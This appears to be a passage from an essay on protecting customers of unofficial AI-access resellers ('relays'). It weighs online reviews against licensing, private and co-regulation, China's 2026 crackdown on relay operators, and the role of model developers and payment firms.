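*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2019) examines whether customers who can see a tradesperson's reviews still care about a licence. It uses data from more than a million requests on an American website where people hire electricians, decorators and other home-improvement workers. A customer describes a job, several workers quote a price, and the customer sees each worker's star rating, number of reviews and, for some, a badge confirming a licence.

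The website checked each uploaded licence against state records before displaying the badge. This took a few days, and the length of the wait was essentially random, so the researchers could compare the same worker's success just before and just after the badge appeared. The badge made no detectable difference to the chance of being hired, whereas a worker's first review brought an immediate jump.

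Similarly, fewer than 1% of recent customers in a separate survey named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone. Only 61% were sure the person they hired had a licence, and most of those had found out when they signed the contract. Stricter state licensing laws were associated with fewer competitors and higher prices, but customers were no happier and no more likely to use the website again.

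The published 2024 version of the study is a little more cautious. Farronato and colleagues write that demand responds more to reviews than to licences, with some evidence that customers treat one as a substitute for the other.

This is the best evidence that reputation can replace some regulation, but it measures the effects of licensing by customer satisfaction. A customer can give five stars to an electrician whose wiring starts a fire four years later. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their measures probably miss hidden quality and may miss rare, serious mistakes. But they cite earlier studies of dentists, contractors and accountants that also found no gain in quality from stricter licensing, so hidden benefits can't be assumed.

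Customers' lack of interest in licences matters more offshore than at home. A licence that nobody looks at can still protect people if the authorities keep unlicensed sellers out. Where anyone can trade without a licence, it protects people only if they consider it when choosing a seller, and this study suggests that very few do.

### The letter in the restaurant window

Inspectors in Los Angeles County had scored restaurants on hygiene for years, but few diners knew the results. In January 1998, shortly after a television exposé of dirty kitchens, the county began issuing grade cards for restaurants to display. Scores of 90 or more earned an A, scores in the 80s a B, and scores in the 70s a C.

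Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to respond to hygiene. Restaurants with an A gained about 5.7% in revenue, while those with a C lost about 1%. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness in the county fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. The paper became a standard example of how public information can make sellers improve.

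The health result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the cards were introduced. Illness then fell in neighbouring counties too, although they hadn't changed their grading. Their criticism doesn't affect the finding that diners preferred restaurants with better grades, but it is no longer clear that the cards kept anyone out of hospital.

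Even on the original account, law and reputation achieved this success together. The county could inspect any kitchen without an invitation, and customers punished the poor performers. A private reviewer would have seen only the dining room, much as a tester of AI relays sees only the answers.

### Private rules usually need a door

Defenders of private enforcement can cite real cases. In *Private Governance* (2015), the economist Edward Stringham describes brokers in seventeenth-century Amsterdam who traded share contracts that courts wouldn't enforce, and London stockbrokers who met in coffeehouses and shut out members who failed to pay. He also describes how PayPal wrote software to catch foreign fraudsters when the police could do little about them. Ranchordás mentions similar arguments about diamond and cotton merchants, and notes that the Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission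 have praised online ratings for helping buyers learn about sellers.

In most of these cases, somebody had the power to exclude people or block their transactions, which a rating site lacks. The London brokers could keep a defaulter out of the room, and PayPal could block a payment. The diamond merchants could expel a member, and American courts would also enforce their arbitrators' decisions.

Arbel (2020) claims in *Reputation Failure* that buyers make mistakes even if they read every review. People write reviews mostly for reasons of their own, such as showing off or taking revenge, and Arbel argues that the information therefore arrives slowly and overrepresents extreme experiences. It can also favour dishonest sellers, who are willing to manipulate it.

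A rating site can rank two sellers in the wrong order when customers with moderate opinions don't post reviews. Suppose customers would give excellent service five stars, adequate service four and terrible service one, but those who receive adequate service never post.

| | Steady relay | Erratic relay |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent experiences | 5% | 50% |
| Adequate experiences | 90% | 25% |
| Terrible experiences | 5% | 25% |
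| True average | 3.9 stars | 3.75 stars |
| Average of posted reviews | 3.0 stars | 3.7 stars |

The erratic relay looks much better, although its customers are five times as likely to have a terrible experience. In Arbel's simulations, buyers likewise often mistakenly preferred the more variable product.

Arbel proposes "reputation-by-regulation", in which law improves the information that buyers receive, rather than having governments abandon reviews and regulate everything directly. Websites would have to treat reviews fairly and explain how they select them. Sellers could reward customers for posting a review as long as the reward didn't depend on the review's content. A business that sued a customer over a bad review would have to meet the higher "actual malice" standard by showing that the customer knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

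Some of this could help relay raters. A $2 credit for every customer who posts a review, good or bad, should bring in some of the missing moderate reviews. Protection from lawsuits would help a tester who accuses a named company of model substitution, especially since an honest test is sometimes wrong.

Law can also make it harder for a seller to escape a bad reputation by changing names. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires larger online marketplaces to collect a trader's name, address, identity document and payment details before the trader sells to consumers. The check doesn't cover a relay that sells through its own website. Still, it addresses a basic weakness of reputation that Friedman and Resnick identified, which is that people can easily change pseudonyms, and it does so without a regulator judging anyone's service.

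Ranchordás takes a similar position. She suggests "co-regulation", in which public authorities and private rating systems work together, and warns that more information doesn't necessarily reduce the need for regulation. The disagreement with writers like Stringham is partly about how far to generalise. A club of a few hundred brokers who met every day had far better information and a far stronger threat than a website of anonymous reviews.

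### Could governments license competing regulators?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a different mixture in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They worry that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. A government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident.
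2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. AI companies must buy regulation from one of these bodies, but may choose which.
4. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods.
5. The government checks their results and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

The third step would require every AI company to submit to a private regulator, whereas a seal such as eCOGRA's is voluntary. The fifth step, which is meant to stop these regulators from competing by being lenient, is probably the hardest. A government can't easily count secret copies of customers' prompts the way it counts car crashes, and it can't tell a clever regulator from a lax one without measuring the outcome.

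Model substitution is a more promising target, because a government could set a limit, say one swapped request in 1,000, and have its own staff make test purchases. The scheme would still need relays willing to register.

American states have considered a related, voluntary scheme in which independent verification organisations examine AI developers. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers. As introduced, the bill also gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their AI. The bill failed, and Connecticut turned to a smaller pilot programme in 2026.

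One objection is that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, as banks chose and paid the agencies that graded their mortgage bonds. A legal defence could make this worse. A lax certifier's seal usually loses value as buyers learn to distrust it, but a seal that protects against lawsuits keeps its value to the developer until the state withdraws its approval. Supporters can reply that the state would license the verifiers and could remove bad ones. It could also assign verifiers at random and pay them from a common pool, changes that helped make pollution audits in Gujarat more honest.

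None of this would attract the operator of an anonymous relay, because a defence against lawsuits is worth nothing to someone nobody can sue. It is worth a lot to a large company in San Francisco, so the reward for being verified would go to companies that the law can already reach.

### What can law do to a seller it cannot find?

On 8 June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security published the warning about relays mentioned earlier, and Xinhua's *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* (2026) reprinted it in full. Besides weak encryption, the warning listed relays that sell users' data to AI companies for training, pass off cheap models as expensive ones, hide malicious code in their responses, or move data abroad without the required security review. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) took the warning as a sign that Beijing was extending its scrutiny from AI developers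 to the services that connect users with them.

The ministry confirmed much of what the academic audits had suggested, but it named no relay. It advised users to remove sensitive details from prompts, change access keys regularly, and stop using any relay that made strange charges. It also gave a hotline for reporting threats to national security, such as the theft of state secrets, but the hotline was not for consumer complaints such as the loss of 200 yuan of credit.

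Police had already caught at least one operator. In May 2026 a man in Shanghai who called himself Guapi announced on a technical forum that he was closing his relay. According to China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), he wrote that police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to AI models, then released him on bail. He said he had handed back illegal gains and paid compensation, but still faced a fine and expected to be convicted. He also said the relay had made no money and he couldn't refund what customers had paid in.

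This is his own account, and he is awaiting trial, which gives him reason to say that the money is gone. If it is true, his customers lost their deposits because the law was enforced against him. Chinese criminal law puts compensation for victims ahead of fines when an offender can't pay both. But his alleged offence was against the companies whose models he obtained, and it is unclear whether customers who bought cheap, unauthorised access would count as victims.

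The case also shows that an operator can be anonymous to customers without being anonymous to payment companies. Customers may know an operator only by a nickname, but many relays take payment through WeChat or Alipay, which have the account holder's real name on record. Police with access to payment records might quickly have identified several of the relay owners whom the academic auditors couldn't. A relay that accepts only cryptocurrency through a server abroad is much harder for police to pursue.

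Other operators noticed, including a relay owner whom China Newsweek calls Tang Ke. Tang saw a competitor hurriedly close a relay that had run for months, and was building a new platform that would sell only officially authorised models, at higher prices. A lawyer told the magazine that an operator with monthly sales of 500,000 yuan and more than 10,000 users could face three to seven years in prison, depending on how the relay obtained its access.

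TMTPost's *AI中转站的生死一梦*, a contributor's article from August, describes operators deleting their social media accounts overnight. Some of its details need caution, since it dates Guapi's arrest to May, which hardly fits a closing notice written the same month after 37 days in custody. But a frightened operator would have reason to delete an account. Doing so would also remove customers' easiest way to ask for a refund and any record that a later buyer might have found.

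### The companies around the seller

A seller that hides from its customers still has to deal with other businesses, some of which know more about it than any rating site does.

| Company | What it can do | How a seller can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer supplying the model | Slow down, close or sue the accounts behind a resale business | Buy new accounts through a middleman |
| Payment firm | Identify the account holder, freeze money or refuse payments | Take cryptocurrency or borrow someone else's account |
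| App store | Check the developer's identity or remove the app | Sell through a website |
| Server company | Shut down the service | Move to another company or country |

Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, has used the first of these. It sells access to Seedance, a video-generating model. On 4 December 2026 it announced that Shanghai police had asked for its help after a fraud involving unofficial Seedance access, with losses of more than 7 million yuan (about $1 million). Phoenix's *火山引擎声明Seedance API转售风险* (2026) reports that the company had pursued more than 100 resale cases in six months. Volcano Engine named five companies it had acted against, through steps such as slowing their access, closing accounts, claiming damages and suing. Its statement didn't link those five to the fraud.

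A hundred cases in six months is about four a week, far more than the police have publicly brought. Volcano Engine can see how its accounts use Seedance, and its contracts let it act without a criminal trial. The five companies it named were also registered businesses, so it didn't have to work out who was behind a nickname.

But an AI developer is an awkward substitute for a regulator. Yicai's *火山引擎发布Seedance API转售事件声明* (2026) reports that Volcano Engine said any unofficial seller of Seedance access was infringing its rights, and that neither it nor ByteDance backed such sellers' promises. Under that rule, an honest unofficial reseller is as unwelcome as a thief, because both take sales from the official channel. When the company closes a reseller's account, the reseller's customers also lose their service, and the reported statement includes no offer to restore it.

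Payment firms have less reason to care who resells a model, and evidence can persuade them. In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy and colleagues studied campaigns against websites selling counterfeit drugs and software. Brand owners made test purchases, traced the bank behind each one and complained to the card networks, and many sellers lost the accounts they needed to take payments. A site that tests relays already makes such purchases. If it also recorded which bank received each payment, it could report relays that fail its tests to the card networks as well as warn readers.

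That would give a rating site part of the "door" it lacks, but at some risk to fairness. A wrong rating could then end a relay's business by cutting off all its card payments, rather than just driving away some customers. A payment firm should want stronger evidence than a single failed fingerprint test, and the seller should have a chance to reply.

App stores have little influence over relays, which developers reach through a web address, but more over companion apps, whose customers mostly use phones. The stores could follow the logic of the Digital Services Act and tie each product's record to a verified person, so that an operator removed for one dangerous app couldn't return with another.

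Intermediaries can also apply a public rule where officials don't inspect. Tang's supplier of model access told him it would deal only with resellers that held an internet-content registration, which requires a company and, for a provincial business, at least 1 million yuan in registered capital. Another operator told China Newsweek that anyone could start a relay for 2,000 to 5,000 yuan. Like the entry fee in Friedman and Resnick's model, the supplier's rule makes it much more expensive to operate under a new name and will keep out some honest people with little money.

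But relays that sell Claude or GPT can't become legal by registering. The lawyer the magazine interviewed said these models have no lawful sales channel in mainland China, however a seller packages them. An operator can switch to authorised Chinese models, as Tang plans to do, but many customers wanted Claude or GPT.

### When a crackdown empties the till

An operator who expects to close soon has little future profit to protect, so a crackdown can lead operators to take their customers' money and disappear sooner. The prepaid provider in the earlier example would do this with its customers' $60,000 once the weekly risk of closure passed about 3.2%. A few well-publicised arrests could easily convince an operator that the risk is higher than that, even if the police didn't know about its relay.

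Punishment can offset this, but only if it falls on theft rather than on operating the business. Suppose the police catch one in five operators who run off with the money, and those caught lose the $60,000 and suffer a punishment they would pay $200,000 to avoid. Running off then gains an operator 0.8 × $60,000 − 0.2 × $200,000 = $8,000 on average. An operator earning a profit of $2,000 a week would stay until the weekly risk of closure reached 20%.

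If the operator faces the same chance of the same punishment whether or not customers get their money back, the $200,000 does not affect the comparison. The only remaining reason to give refunds is that the police might recover the money anyway. Authorities that want to close relays without hurting their customers could therefore promise a lighter penalty to operators who announce a closing date, stop taking deposits and refund every balance. They would have to make the offer before the arrests began, while the operators still had the money.

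A crackdown also changes who remains in business. The United States banned gambling companies from accepting payments for illegal online bets in 2006. PartyGaming, which ran the largest poker site and was listed in London, stopped serving Americans. Full Tilt and the owner of Absolute Poker stayed, and prosecutors later alleged that the poker companies had disguised gamblers' payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls. The law drove a company with public accounts out of the American market and left players with companies willing to take more legal risk, including two where players later found cheating or missing deposits.

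Relays may follow the same pattern. Tang, who worries about prison and wants to work legally, is leaving the grey market. Operators who take cryptocurrency from abroad have less to fear, so they will make up a larger share of the sellers left for customers who still want cheap access to Claude.

Still, prosecutors eventually recovered money for Full Tilt's customers, which no reviewer could have done. In 2012 the rival site PokerStars settled its own case by agreeing to forfeit $547 million to the US government and to repay $184 million that Full Tilt owed to players abroad. American players began to receive refunds in 2014, almost three years after Full Tilt stopped paying them. The money came from a rich competitor that American prosecutors could reach, and Guapi doesn't appear to have a competitor like that.
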